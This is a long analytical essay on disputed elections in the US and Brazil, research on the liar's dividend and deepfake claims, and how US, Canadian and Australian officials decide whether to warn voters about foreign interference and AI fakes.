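For months before the 2020 US presidential election, Donald Trump said that he could only lose through fraud, and he claimed victory on election night. Joe Biden won the popular vote by seven million, but his Electoral College victory depended on about 43,000 votes in three states. Trump and his allies lost some 60 lawsuits over the election. On 6 January 2021, thousands of his supporters stormed the Capitol, where Congress was certifying the result. Republican lawmakers in Arizona later commissioned an audit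 of the ballots in the state's largest county. The audit found no evidence of fraud, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam* (2026).

After the 2020 US presidential election, Trump's lawyers alleged plots involving voting machines and foreign governments. The plots were invented, and the allegations did not involve AI or come from official warnings. Official reassurance did not prevent the dispute. A few days after the vote, federal and state election officials called the election "the most secure in American history", and Trump dismissed the head of CISA, the agency that published the statement.

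Four years of official statements about Russian interference in 2016 may have prepared some Democrats to doubt the next election. But the people who rejected the 2020 result were mostly Trump supporters, who had been the least inclined to believe those statements.

Before Brazil's 2022 election, President Jair Bolsonaro attacked the country's electronic voting machines for well over a year, including in a July speech to foreign ambassadors. In October he lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 49.1 to 50.9 percent. Three weeks later his Liberal Party asked the Superior Electoral Court to throw out the votes from most of the machines, citing a software fault. The court refused and fined the party and its allies 22.9 million reais (over $4 million) for bad faith. On 8 January 2023 Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. In 2025 the Supreme Court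 sentenced him to 27 years in prison for leading a coup attempt.

Both presidents prepared their supporters before the vote, and neither needed faked evidence to make claims about the count. Elections have always had misprinted ballots, late results and software faults that a leader can use to support such claims. Elite claims therefore seem to be enough to cause a serious dispute, at least where the leader is president and millions of people trust him more than they trust the officials.

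### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 AI fakes were common, and officials had been warning about them for two years, but few prominent losing candidates blamed them for their defeat. In Honduras, the defeated governing party called for the November 2025 presidential election to be annulled, partly because Trump had endorsed a rival. That was a complaint about foreign interference, but the endorsement was public.

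Lula beat Flávio Bolsonaro, son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, by 51.79 to 48.21 percent in Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Bolsonaro said it was "impossible" to recognise the result and asked for its annulment. If losing candidates tended to blame AI, he would have been likely to do so, because he had led in the first round, the margin was small, his supporters already distrusted the system and Brazil's courts had just been debating deepfakes.

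Flávio Bolsonaro's argument was about the electoral court's last-minute decision to extend voting by two hours. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) describes chaos at some polling places that evening. VEJA's *Campanhas de Flávio e Lula pedem ao TSE prorrogação do horário* (2026) reported that afternoon that both campaigns had asked for more time because of rain and transport problems. The president of the electoral court, whom Bolsonaro's father had appointed to the Supreme Court, said the extension had not changed the result, according to MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son’s case* (2026).

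The allegation of interference came from the winner, Lula, who said he had defeated foreign interference on digital platforms and called for stronger regulation. The best-known AI fake of the campaign came from the losing side. At the Liberal Party's convention in July, an AI-generated video showed Jair Bolsonaro, who was in prison, endorsing his son. Savarese (2026) reports in *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* that the court voted 4 to 3 not to punish the candidate, because the party had shown the video at a private event before his candidacy was official.

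The Liberal Party recognised Lula's victory the next day, while its candidate, Bolsonaro, tried to revoke Lula's ticket, according to The Rio Times' *Bolsonaro's Party Recognizes Lula's Win* (2026). Trump called the vote "rigged" without offering evidence, according to Kahn's *Bolsonaro's party accepts Brazil election defeat, but he refuses to concede* (2026). In 2022, the party had gone to court to overturn its defeat. Warnings about AI multiplied between the two elections, so they can't explain why the party became more willing to accept defeat, but a large fine and the elder Bolsonaro's prison sentence might.

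#### The US midterms

The American midterms a week later should have been the worst case, but by the end of election night no major Republican figure had disputed the results. The next day even Trump seemed to accept them after ten years of fraud claims, according to Parks (2026) in *Democrats won big in the midterms*. His administration had spent months suing state election officials and warning election workers about prosecution, as Huseman (2026) describes in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*. Campaigns had spent $187 million on AI-made advertisements, and warnings about AI interference had peaked in October.

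Trump changed his mind within a week. On 9 November he revived the claim of fraud without identifying any machines or ballots, according to AFP's *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (2026). Schneid's *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results* (2026) calls this a familiar playbook. Trump asked how the polls could have been so wrong and complained about large batches of early votes. "It's all about the machines", he wrote, in a post quoted by Cohen (2026) in *‘Too big to rig’*. He did not blame AI. Before the vote, activists had circulated theories about foreign parts in voting machines, non-citizens on the rolls and postal ballots, much like those of 2020.

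This time many of the activists declined to join him. Ali Alexander, an organiser of the "Stop the Steal" movement in 2020, said the defeat was legitimate and that he would not protest. Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, told him in an open letter to stop shifting the blame. Seth Keshel, who had long promoted fraud claims, disputed the new ones online.

One explanation is that the Democrats won by too much. Klawans (2026) reports in *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims* that a Trump adviser called the result "essentially too big to rig". David Becker, who runs a nonpartisan centre on election administration, doubts that margins matter much to people who make money from conspiracy theories. The survey experiment by Tobin and colleagues also found no clear effect of the margin on suspicion of fraud, but its participants judged single House races,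 and a national landslide may be harder to explain away. It also matters that Trump had accepted the results for several days, because his supporters had heard other explanations for the defeat before he alleged fraud.

Candidates complained about AI, mostly before the vote and about particular advertisements. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reported in early October that they were turning to lawyers. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) presents the case over a deepfake advertisement about the senator, Cathy Kipp, as precedent-setting. These disputes were about who may say what in a campaign. They can damage trust, but a candidate who sues over an advertisement is using the courts as intended and has not said that the vote was invalid.

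A group's fake video showed James Talarico calling Jesus a radical feminist, which gave him as good a reason as anyone to blame a defeat on AI. We can't know whether he would have, because he won his Senate race in Texas. The number of such complaints depends on who loses. Most AI advertisements came from the Republican side and most of the losers were Republicans, so the autumn of 2026 was a weaker test of whether losers would blame AI than a narrow Democratic defeat would have been.

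Still, the shortage of examples counts against the strong version of the thesis. If two years of alarm had made AI a persuasive reason to reject results, ambitious losing candidates would have cited it, but they blamed voting machines and polling station opening hours instead.

### The liar's dividend

The day after the Texas vote, a statement circulated in which the loser, Ken Paxton, said he could not accept that his defeat was "free or fair". Lead Stories' *Ken Paxton Did NOT Release Statement Saying He 'Cannot Accept' His Defeat* (2026) reports that the statement was fake and that Paxton had admitted losing. A fake refusal to concede threatens acceptance of the result more directly than most campaign fakes do.

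In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters mistook his genuine concession video for a deepfake. Trump had posted it the day after the attack on the Capitol, and in it he acknowledged that a new administration would take office on 20 January.

This resembles the liar's dividend, except that there was no liar. The supporters came up with the excuse unprompted, and it let them reject their leader's words in favor of what they wanted to believe. They only needed to know that such fakes exist, which people learn from warnings. It is unknown how many people believed the excuse, and those who did were already certain that Trump had won.

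Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the ordinary version, in which the politician lies. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's real scandal and then of a response the researchers had made up. In some cases the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, and in others he apologised or kept silent. The researchers then compared how willing participants were to support him.

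The full paper by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno describes two forms of the false dismissal. One appeals to informational uncertainty, the idea that there are so many fakes that nobody can know what is true. The other, oppositional rallying, appeals to loyalty by presenting the story as an attack by the other side and urging supporters to unite. Warnings about AI should make the first more effective, since it relies on people believing that fakes are everywhere, while the second would work even if deepfakes didn't exist.

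Both forms of false claim raised support among voters of different parties. Lying worked better than apologising or saying nothing, which is discouraging for political accountability. The false claims worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. Williamson describes the same contrast in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, and Schiff and colleagues add in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, a 2024 article for the Brookings Institution, that this is currently the case. The claims did not lower people's general trust in the media.

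The difference between text and video is what one would expect if people still trusted video more than written reports. Someone who reads that a politician insulted a widow has to trust the reporter, while a viewer of the video can see it happen. So the dividend was largest for text, where AI was least needed, since politicians could call a newspaper story false long before anyone could fake a video. If warnings have an effect of their own, it should appear in the video experiments, where Schiff and colleagues found little effect.

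That finding may not last. The experiments were run before video generators became good and cheap, and the deepfake warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested made people noticeably more likely to call a real clip fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) consider the earlier evidence on video inconclusive. In their new experiment, a politician responded to video evidence of a scandal with either a false deepfake claim or an apology. They asked participants about his leadership and how much the recording might have been manipulated.

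In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain. Fact-checks are harder to make work in an election dispute, because a candidate can dismiss genuine footage of an orderly count every day and his supporters may never see the correction. In 2020, most Trump supporters opened no article that challenged the fraud claims with evidence. The experiments also measured support for a politician caught in a scandal. They did not test whether people would accept "that video is fake" as a reason to reject an election result, or whether they would accept it more readily after hearing a warning.

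### The election without the warnings

We can't observe the same election both with and without warnings about AI interference. Flávio Bolsonaro complained about opening hours in a country where courts and newspapers had talked about deepfakes all year. We don't know whether he would have conceded, or whether more of his voters would have accepted the result, if there had been fewer warnings. Romania comes closest to a repeat because it held two votes within six months, but the candidates and nearly everything voters knew had changed.

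Disputed elections also attract more attention than conceded ones. Kamala Harris conceded the day after the 2024 US presidential election, at the end of a year of constant warnings about AI, but concessions like hers rarely become case studies. A list of only disputed elections will exaggerate whatever they have in common. It would be fairer to count all the elections that officials warned about and see how many ended in a refusal to accept the result, but countries where officials warn loudly face different threats from other countries.

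A third difficulty is that a leader's supporters may not have the same reasons as he does. Trump blamed the machines in November 2026, but some of the Republicans who agreed that the midterms were unfair may have been thinking of faked videos, or of nothing in particular. The cases are good evidence about leaders, who state their grounds in public and have to defend them in court, but much weaker evidence about whether a year of warnings had made voters on the losing side a little more willing to listen to a leader's claims.

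## How governments decide whether to warn voters

Officials who learn of a plan to mislead voters can warn the public, which may make people doubt the election, or stay silent, which leaves voters unprepared for the deception. The United States, Canada and Australia have handled this choice differently. In the United States and Canada, investigators later questioned officials about their reasons. The officials' answers are good evidence of why governments warn voters or stay silent, but much weaker evidence of how either choice affects voters.

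### The United States in 2016

In June 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that Russian government hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's network. Most senior officials at first took this for ordinary espionage. On 22 July WikiLeaks released about 20,000 of the committee's emails. Before the end of the month, CIA director John Brennan briefed the White House on secret intelligence that changed its view. The Obama administration publicly blamed Russia on 7 October, about ten weeks after the briefing.

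The third volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in February 2020, examines the delay in warning voters. One reason was the fear that a warning would itself make people distrust the election. White House chief of staff Denis McDonough and national security adviser Susan Rice both said they did not want to do the Russians' "dirty work" for them. Officials also worried about looking partisan, because Obama was campaigning for Hillary Clinton nearly every day and her opponent, Donald Trump, was already calling the election rigged.

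Officials also hesitated because they did not know how far Russia had got into state election systems, and they feared that it might retaliate by altering registration records or vote totals. Rice wanted the intelligence agencies to reach a firm, unanimous conclusion first, and her deputy, Avril Haines, thought that retracting any part of a warning would hurt the government's credibility. Better evidence could settle these doubts, but it would not remove the fear that a warning would itself damage confidence in the election.

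On 8 September, officials asked senior members of Congress from both parties for a joint statement. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, recalled Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, telling officials to be careful that they were "not getting used". Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the intelligence committee, remembered McConnell asking whether a public letter would add to Russia's efforts, which the White House also worried about. The letter that congressional leaders sent to state election officials mentioned "malefactors" but not Russia. Six days before that letter, two Democrats, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, had publicly blamed Russian intelligence agencies. The first public attribution by anyone in government therefore came from one party, which the administration had hoped to avoid.

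The statement of 7 October 2016 combined a warning with reassurance. The intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security said they were confident that Russia's government had directed the email thefts. They declined to blame it for the probing of state election systems, and said that changing the vote count by cyberattack would be extremely difficult. Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, expected front-page news, but the public reaction was muted. About half an hour after the statement, the *Washington Post* published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women, and WikiLeaks then began releasing the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman.

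Officials had delayed partly because they feared a strong public reaction, but there was hardly any. That doesn't prove they were wrong, since the same statement in August would have had less competition for attention.

The committee called the decisions to limit and delay information understandable, but concluded that they had constrained the government's response. It recommended that officials tell the public about such a campaign as soon as possible, "even if the information is incomplete", because inaccurate accounts spread while officials wait. Five Republican senators called the administration's response inept. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, blamed the administration for briefing too few members of Congress, and blamed Republican leaders for refusing to acknowledge the interference. He thought a warning from both parties might have helped people resist Russia's social media operations.

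These verdicts were made in hindsight. In 2016 officials believed that their private warnings to Moscow had worked, but the senators knew that Russian hackers had gone on to send more than 100 malicious emails to election officials and organisations in Florida days before the vote. The committee reported no survey of public trust before or after the statement. Its case for speaking sooner rests on reasoning about how rumours spread, and nobody tested whether the fear that had delayed the warning was justified.

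The fullest official account of Russian interference in the 2016 US election came out after the vote. Obama ordered it in December, and the intelligence agencies published a version on 6 January 2017. By then Democrats had lost and had a strong incentive to use the findings to challenge the result.

### Canada's protocol

Canada's government had followed the allegations of interference in the American and French elections of 2016 and 2017, and it set rules for warnings before it needed them. Under the Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*, which dates from 2019, five senior civil servants decide whether to announce interference during a campaign. They are the head of the civil service, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the deputy ministers of justice, public safety and foreign affairs. The procedure has five steps:

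1. Security agencies brief the five, known as the Panel, throughout the campaign.
2. An agency head who learns of interference consults the other agencies and informs the Panel. Unless security reasons prevent it, the agencies also tell the affected candidate or party.
3. The Panel decides by consensus whether the threshold for an announcement has been reached.
4. If so, it gives the prime minister, the other main party leaders and the electoral authority, Elections Canada, the same briefing.
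5. Immediately afterwards, the head of the civil service or the security agencies tell the public what happened, what they know about it and how people can protect themselves.

The threshold for a warning is an incident, or several together, that threatens Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. The Panel considers how badly the incident affects voters, whether it could undermine the election's credibility, and how confident officials are in the intelligence. It does not respond to ordinary political argument, even when that argument is misleading. Elections Canada handles problems with running the election. Party leaders are told of the decision but have no say in it, so no politician can block an announcement the way US congressional leaders could in effect block a joint statement in 2016.

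Officials deliberately set a high threshold. One told reporters that 20 or 30 interventions would themselves disrupt an election, CJME reported. HuffPost Canada quoted the same official on the need for consensus: "If there is no agreement, there is no announcement." *Final Report* (Hogue, 2025), from the public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue, adds that an announcement could immediately lower confidence, that voters might think the Panel partisan, and that a foreign state might stage an incident to provoke an announcement.

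A high threshold also makes any announcement more alarming, because the public would know that five officials had unanimously judged the election to be in danger. The Panel had no established way to tell voters about a real but minor operation without suggesting that the threat was much more serious.

#### Silence in 2019 and 2021

The Panel made no announcement in either election. In 2019 it heard unconfirmed intelligence that buses had brought international students to vote in a Liberal Party nomination contest in Don Valley North, a Toronto district, and that people associated with an agent for China had given them false documents. Security officials briefed the Liberal Party but not the public. When a website published false stories about Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, other outlets debunked them, and the Panel concluded that the media had corrected the problem themselves.

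In 2021, Chinese-language outlets falsely reported that the Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, would ban the social media platform WeChat. They also misrepresented a proposal by Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament, for a register of foreign agents. The Panel couldn't reliably attribute the reports to China or distinguish them from ordinary debate. Hogue thought its decision not to warn voters was reasonable on the evidence it had, but she rejected the idea that the media correct themselves, because a falsehood may do its damage before it fades.

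Chiu lost his seat, and Hogue found it reasonably possible that the false stories had affected that result. Chiu had reported the stories to the intelligence service, which did not contact him again until the autumn of 2023, after press reports based on apparent leaks. The Conservatives had better grounds for complaint than most losing parties, yet they accepted the national result and told the inquiry that foreign interference had not kept them out of power.

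### What the Hogue inquiry found

In early 2023 Canadian media published reports, some based on leaks, about Chinese interference in the two elections. In March the government appointed a special rapporteur, who reported in May that there was no reason to question either result. A majority of Canadians still wanted a public inquiry, and he resigned in June. Hogue's inquiry, whose terms all the main parties had agreed on, began in September and heard more than 150 witnesses.

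Hogue found that interference had not changed which party governed but might have affected the result in a few districts. She called the decline in public confidence in Canadian democracy "perhaps the greatest harm" and attributed it both to the interference and to the attention it had received. Much of the damage came from media reports that were incomplete because journalists had only pieces of the story.

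Her conclusion comes closer than that of any other official inquiry to finding that alarm did more harm than interference. But she judged the two causes together, so her conclusion can't show how much each contributed. In the inquiry's public consultation, people from diaspora communities described threats, surveillance and attacks on their reputations by foreign states. Some said they had less confidence in Canada's elections because not everybody could exercise their rights safely. Their distrust came from interference itself, so calmer news coverage would not have removed it.

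Hogue blamed government secrecy for much of the public's dependence on leaks. The Commonwealth Round Table's *Canadian democracy and foreign interference* interprets the inquiry as suggesting that openness might have prevented the uproar. That is plausible, but an official disclosure also did harm. In June 2024 a committee of parliamentarians reported that some of their colleagues were "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign interference. Hogue found no evidence of traitors in parliament, and thought the committee had been more definite than the intelligence justified. According to CTV News' *No evidence of traitors*, she wrote that the committee's allegations had helped erode trust.

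Intelligence can also turn out to be wrong. The government gave the inquiry a list of seven major suspected cases, then had to delete one because public records contradicted it. A government that follows the American senators' advice to publish incomplete information risks making a similar mistake in public during a campaign.

Hogue wrote that the extent of successful interference should not be overblown, but she also called the manipulation of information an "existential threat" to Canadian democracy. Global News (2025) described this as an ominous warning and noted that she never explained exactly why disinformation was a greater danger than older forms of interference.

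### Canada's briefings in 2025

For the election of 28 April 2025, Canadian officials could act without making a public announcement. The Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions* lists milder options, such as raising media awareness, contacting the communities at risk and making diplomatic protests. To choose among them, the Panel considers how far a story has spread, whether anyone has debunked it and how close election day is.

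Officials also briefed the media regularly during the campaign. On 7 April, according to the Government of Canada's *Update on Canada's Actions to Protect General Election 45* (2025), they disclosed an operation on WeChat. In *Information operation on WeChat targeting the 45th General Election* (2025), the SITE Task Force named the account, linked it to a Chinese Communist Party commission and said that it aimed to shape how Chinese Canadians saw Prime Minister Mark Carney. The Deep Dive's *China Denies Role in WeChat Campaign Targeting Canada's Carney* reports that officials said at the same time that the Panel had judged the operation would not affect a free and fair election.

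On 21 April, a week before election day and on the last day of advance voting, officials disclosed an operation against Joe Tay, the Conservative candidate in Don Valley North. The Hong Kong authorities had offered HK$1 million for his arrest. A later official account, RRM Canada's *G7 members and others targeted in PRC-linked information operation*, dates the start of the operation to shortly after 24 December, nearly four months before the disclosure.

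The disclosures concerned a Liberal and a Conservative, which made it harder to accuse the officials of taking sides. BNN Bloomberg's *Instances of foreign election interference observed but didn't impact 2025 vote* (2025) reports that in October the security agencies published their review of threats to a general election for the first time, and that officials concluded Canadians had voted freely and fairly despite the interference. This conclusion does not establish whether the briefings made voters more or less confident in the election.

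### American warnings from 2024 to 2026

By 2024 American agencies had become much quicker to speak publicly. On 24 October a video spread online that appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. County officials said the same day that it was fake. On 25 October the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly attributed it to Russian influence actors and said they expected more such material before and after the vote. On 1 November they blamed Russia for another video, in which a man who said he was from Haiti claimed to have voted illegally in Georgia. They issued a third statement on 4 November, the eve of the election, about a fake interview alleging fraud in Arizona.

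Each statement addressed specific false content, and voters could use it at once. The agencies did not have to decide whether the election as a whole was in danger. They did not rely on secret intelligence alone, because local officials could show that the ballots or the claims were false. The agencies added who was responsible, which a county office cannot find out. Their warnings covered manufactured videos in general, whether or not AI had made them.

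The fakes all suggested fraud against Trump, so the three federal statements would have mattered most if he had lost and his supporters had been looking for evidence of fraud. He won, so the election did not test this. Linegar and colleagues surveyed a panel before and after the vote, over almost the same days, but Republicans' confidence rose so much after the victory that any effect of the statements would be impossible to see.

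The federal government then dismantled much of this system. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and CISA cut its election security work. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced plans to shrink the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence. DiMolfetta reported in October 2026 that cooperation with the states, technology companies and other industry partners had weakened.

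The FBI and CISA still published notices in October 2026, but these were about scams and phishing. The warning that Russia was targeting Democrats came from two senior Democrats in Congress, much as the first attribution in 2016 had come from Feinstein and Schiff. Voters who heard it had to consider that it came from members of the party it described as the victim. Confidence in elections rose after the midterms, but the Democrats' victory is at least as likely to explain the rise as the drop in official communication. No survey in the evidence so far compares people who heard a federal warning with people who did not.

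### Australia's register

The Australian Electoral Commission, which runs federal elections, publishes a list of false claims about the voting process alongside the correct information. During the 2025 campaign it corrected nine, including the claims about missing ballots and erased pencil votes and one about substantial errors in the electoral roll. Biddle and colleagues explain that the number is small because the commission lists only claims about the process it oversees, which it is in a position to correct.

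The Australian commission needs to know only whether a claim about its own work is true. It doesn't assess the motives of foreign governments or estimate whether a lie has changed votes, so it can publish a correction without announcing that the election is in danger. Canada's Panel has almost the opposite remit, since it leaves the administration of elections to Elections Canada.

In *Managing electoral disinformation*, Maley explains that the Australian Electoral Commission has a legal duty to promote public awareness of elections, but that how actively it fights disinformation depends on who leads it. Tom Rogers, who retired as commissioner in late 2024, took a more active role than any predecessor, and his acting successor continued that approach. Australian law makes the same distinction as the commission's disinformation register. It forbids misleading people about how to cast a vote,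 but the High Court has ruled that the provision doesn't cover lies that might influence whom they vote for.

The register does not cover most political falsehoods. Maley cites a survey of more than 7,000 Australians during the campaign in which at least two-thirds said they had already encountered false or misleading election information. Most of them were probably thinking of more than the nine claims on the register.

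Trust in the count was high, and satisfaction with democracy rose by about six points between the start of the campaign and the days after the vote. But Biddle and colleagues did not set out to test the register's effect, and Maley describes other conditions that could explain the trust. Australians vote on paper, candidates can send observers to watch the count, and politicians have long agreed that the commission is trustworthy. When the Liberal candidate in Bradfield went to court over her narrow defeat in 2025, she said that there was "no question regarding the integrity of our electoral system". A register probably works best where losing candidates already express that kind of confidence in the electoral system.

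### How the approaches differ

| Case | What officials had to establish before speaking | What they told voters | When | Who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2016 | Russia's responsibility, with high confidence | Russia directed the email thefts; changing the count would be very hard | 32 days before the election | Intelligence and homeland security chiefs |
| Canada, 2019 and 2021 | A threat to a free and fair election, by consensus | Nothing | No announcement | Nobody |
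| Canada, 2025 | An operation worth disclosing, even if minor | Names of the targets and platforms | 21 and 7 days before | Civil servants at media briefings |
| US, 2024 | That specific content was a Russian fake | Which content was false and who was behind it | 11, 4 and 1 days before | Three federal agencies |
| Australia, 2025 | That a claim about voting was false | The claim and the correct information | As claims appeared | Electoral commission |

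How late officials can safely issue a warning depends on what it claims. In September 2016 FBI director James Comey wanted to publish an article about Russian interference, but by October he thought it was too late for the bureau even to sign the joint statement. His deputy, Andrew McCabe, said Comey felt the election was too close for the statement to have the intended effect. In 2024 the FBI signed a statement the night before the vote. A broad statement that a foreign state is helping one candidate may influence how people vote, and the other side has little time to respond. Correcting a fake ballot video carries less of that risk and is most useful while the video is spreading. Romania's president declassified intelligence only after the first round, too late to prepare voters, so it could only call their decision into question.

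Narrow corrections are also easier to get right, because an election office can check its own ballots, while an intelligence agency has to infer what a foreign government intended. But, like explanations of safeguards, they do little against AI-made persuasion.

The choice of speaker is harder to settle in advance. Carey and colleagues found that testimony from Republican officials was modestly more effective than neutral articles about safeguards at persuading Republicans that Biden had won. But a government can't order its opponents to testify, as the Obama administration discovered. Hogue suggested that Canada consider adding a sixth member to the Panel from outside government, who would be appointed after consultation with all the parties in the House of Commons and could make any announcement. The parties' involvement might make losing voters more willing to believe the warning, but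 the Panel would need one more person's agreement before issuing it.

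## The case for restraint and the case for transparency

Officials, journalists and researchers get conflicting advice on how to talk about AI and elections. Some researchers want them to tone down the warnings, because alarm can destroy more trust than it protects. Others, including a former intelligence officer and the judge who led Canada's inquiry, think voters are told too little. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since very few advocates of restraint want officials to hide an operation they have discovered, and most advocates of transparency accept that a careless announcement can do harm.

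### Restraint

The argument for restraint begins with the gap between predictions about AI in elections and what happened. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay write in *Don't Panic Yet* that they doubted AI would matter much in elections even before 2024, and that year turned out roughly as they expected. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch similarly think the public fears disinformation more than research on its reach justifies. If the danger is small, a frightening warning gives little protection, and even a slight loss of trust outweighs that benefit. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, one alarmist article slightly lowered satisfaction with democracy, although they could not show that it made people less willing to accept election results.

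Simon and Altay also explain why alarm would exceed the evidence. A company that lets people believe its chatbot could swing an election is advertising the chatbot. Experts who make bold claims get more attention and funding than cautious ones, and politicians may find a new technology easier to discuss than inequality. These incentives don't show that any particular warning is false, and Simon and Altay accept that many people who give these warnings are sincere, including some who have watched governments use digital tools against them. But the incentives are a reason to expect errors about the threat to be mostly exaggerations.

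Simon and Altay also worry about the laws that alarm makes possible. Readers of the alarmist article became slightly more willing to restrict false information online, and the survey questions made the tradeoff explicit, such as government action "even if it limits people from freely publishing" information. Simon and Altay fear sweeping rules that stifle legitimate dispute while missing the actual threats to elections. They add that governments make propaganda too, and that the US Department of Defense has explored creating fake online personas. People can support a narrow rule, such as a label on AI advertisements, without having panicked. But a bad speech law passed during a period of alarm could stay in force for decades, even if readers' gloom about democracy may lift within a week.

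Attention to AI can also displace attention to other problems. Simon and Altay think that purges of voter rolls, gerrymandering, intimidation of election workers, weakened electoral authorities and attacks on journalists probably threaten elections more than AI does. Even within AI, they think the focus on deceived voters hides abuses such as fake nude images of women, which may drive women out of politics. The objection is weaker where AI contributes to the other threats, such as intimidation. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of election falsehoods, and that AI is part of the reason.

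Vague warnings can hurt particular groups too. According to ISD's *Unsubstantiated Claims of Foreign Meddling will Sow Division and Damage Democracy*, alleging Chinese influence campaigns without giving evidence or detail could alienate Chinese Australians and feed racism against them. Foreign operations often target diaspora voters, as the WeChat operation in Canada did, so officials who make these voters feel accused may lose the audience that most needs the warning.

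None of these researchers recommends silence. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that public communicators must not downplay or ignore the dangers, and should report how far disinformation reaches and how much it persuades, or at least admit what is unknown. Simon and Altay say their paper does not prove that AI poses no risks or justify letting AI companies do as they like. Schmitt and Milzner (2025), in *Real Danger or Moral Panic*, object to "premature alarmism" and want better media literacy instead. The FBI's notice about election scams meets this standard, but the headline that turned it into a torrent does not.

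However, proportionate warnings are hard to get right. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, people who read the "balanced" article rated disinformation a smaller problem than people who read nothing, though still a sizeable one. An official who gave the same kind of context about a real operation might make voters less watchful, which would be fine if the operation were as weak as the context implied. The case for restraint therefore depends on judging the size of the danger correctly.

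### Transparency

The argument that voters are entitled to know about foreign interference does not depend on how the knowledge affects their trust. Officials who keep quiet about a foreign state's attempts to manipulate voters, so that voters will go on trusting the election, are also managing voters' opinions, though with better motives. Bateman (2020), in *American Voters Deserve Facts on Outside Influence on this Election*, drew on years as an intelligence officer to argue that the public is the main defence against foreign influence, and that intelligence agencies should therefore treat citizens as customers with an urgent need to know.

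Writing in July 2020, Bateman complained that the director of national intelligence had published a two-sentence assessment of Russian influence efforts more than a year earlier, and that the whole primary season had then passed without official word on the subject. Anonymous sources told reporters that Moscow was helping Donald Trump, the White House pointed to secret briefings that contradicted this, and later stories suggested that the early ones had overstated the intelligence. Voters could not check any of these claims. Bateman wanted the agencies to publish their conclusions (who is doing this, how and why) and keep their sources secret, as they had done in their January 2017 report on Russia. He thought that report's main fault was that it came after the vote.

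That same month the security think tank CNAS (2020) called for a new playbook so that the agencies, policymakers and the public would share expectations about what officials disclose. Bateman conceded that a botched disclosure could itself become a form of election interference, and that careless disclosures might cause panic and help an adversary discredit the result, but he thought leaks were worse.

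Judge Hogue reached a similar view in Canada, calling the government's efforts to inform the public "piecemeal and underwhelming". In *Recommendations to Better Protect Against Foreign Interference in Canada's Democratic Institutions*, Hogue (2025) adds that the public is largely unaware of the government's work to counter interference. Many Canadians may therefore believe that it has done nothing, which she thinks lowers their confidence. Secrecy about the defences can reduce trust even if nobody leaks anything about the attacks. According to a paper from the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard, hostile states' stories also gain more traction where a government has not provided reliable information.

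Secrecy can also hold back good news. In September 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reported on a classified assessment that American intelligence agencies had completed the year before. The agencies found that Russia, China and Iran all ran influence campaigns in 2024, with Russia favouring Trump, but found no evidence that anyone succeeded in interfering. The public learned this from anonymous sources, six weeks before the next election. The government had published versions of such assessments after the 2020 and 2022 elections. It is hard to see whom the secrecy helped, since the finding was the kind of context that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ask for, and advocates of both restraint and transparency had reason to want it published.

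Warnings also let platforms look for the accounts involved, journalists check a story before repeating it, and county offices prepare a response. Just before the 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quoted a CNN report that cuts to federal programmes had hobbled intelligence officials' ability to pass information to election officials. The chance to act is a strong argument for warning platforms and election offices, but a weaker one for warning the public, since officials can brief platforms privately. But private briefings leave out voters and most reporters.

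### Where the two sides part

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the small effects of single warnings to accumulate, because people hear warnings from many sources over years. That may be right, but small effects can also fade before the next message arrives. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports an experiment on rumours that provides some evidence on fading. Americans read false stories about elections, some after receiving a prebunking message prepared with the help of AI. The table below averages the results for three of the rumours (voter fraud, inflated voter rolls and hacking) across Democrats, independents and Republicans, weighting each party group equally.

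| Share who believed the rumours | Before reading them | Just after | When contacted again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prebunking | 45% | 51% | 45% |
| With prebunking | 47% | 45% | 44% |

The rumours raised belief, but the effect had gone by the time the researchers followed up. The figures for individual party groups vary widely, so only the averages deserve much weight. If the effect of warnings fades in the same way, then warnings, like falsehoods, build up only in people who hear them often. Most voters probably hear more warnings than fraud claims, since most Trump supporters opened no article about fraud in the months around the 2020 election. This favours restraint. The opposite is true of the minority who read such articles constantly, who are also the people most likely to reject a result.

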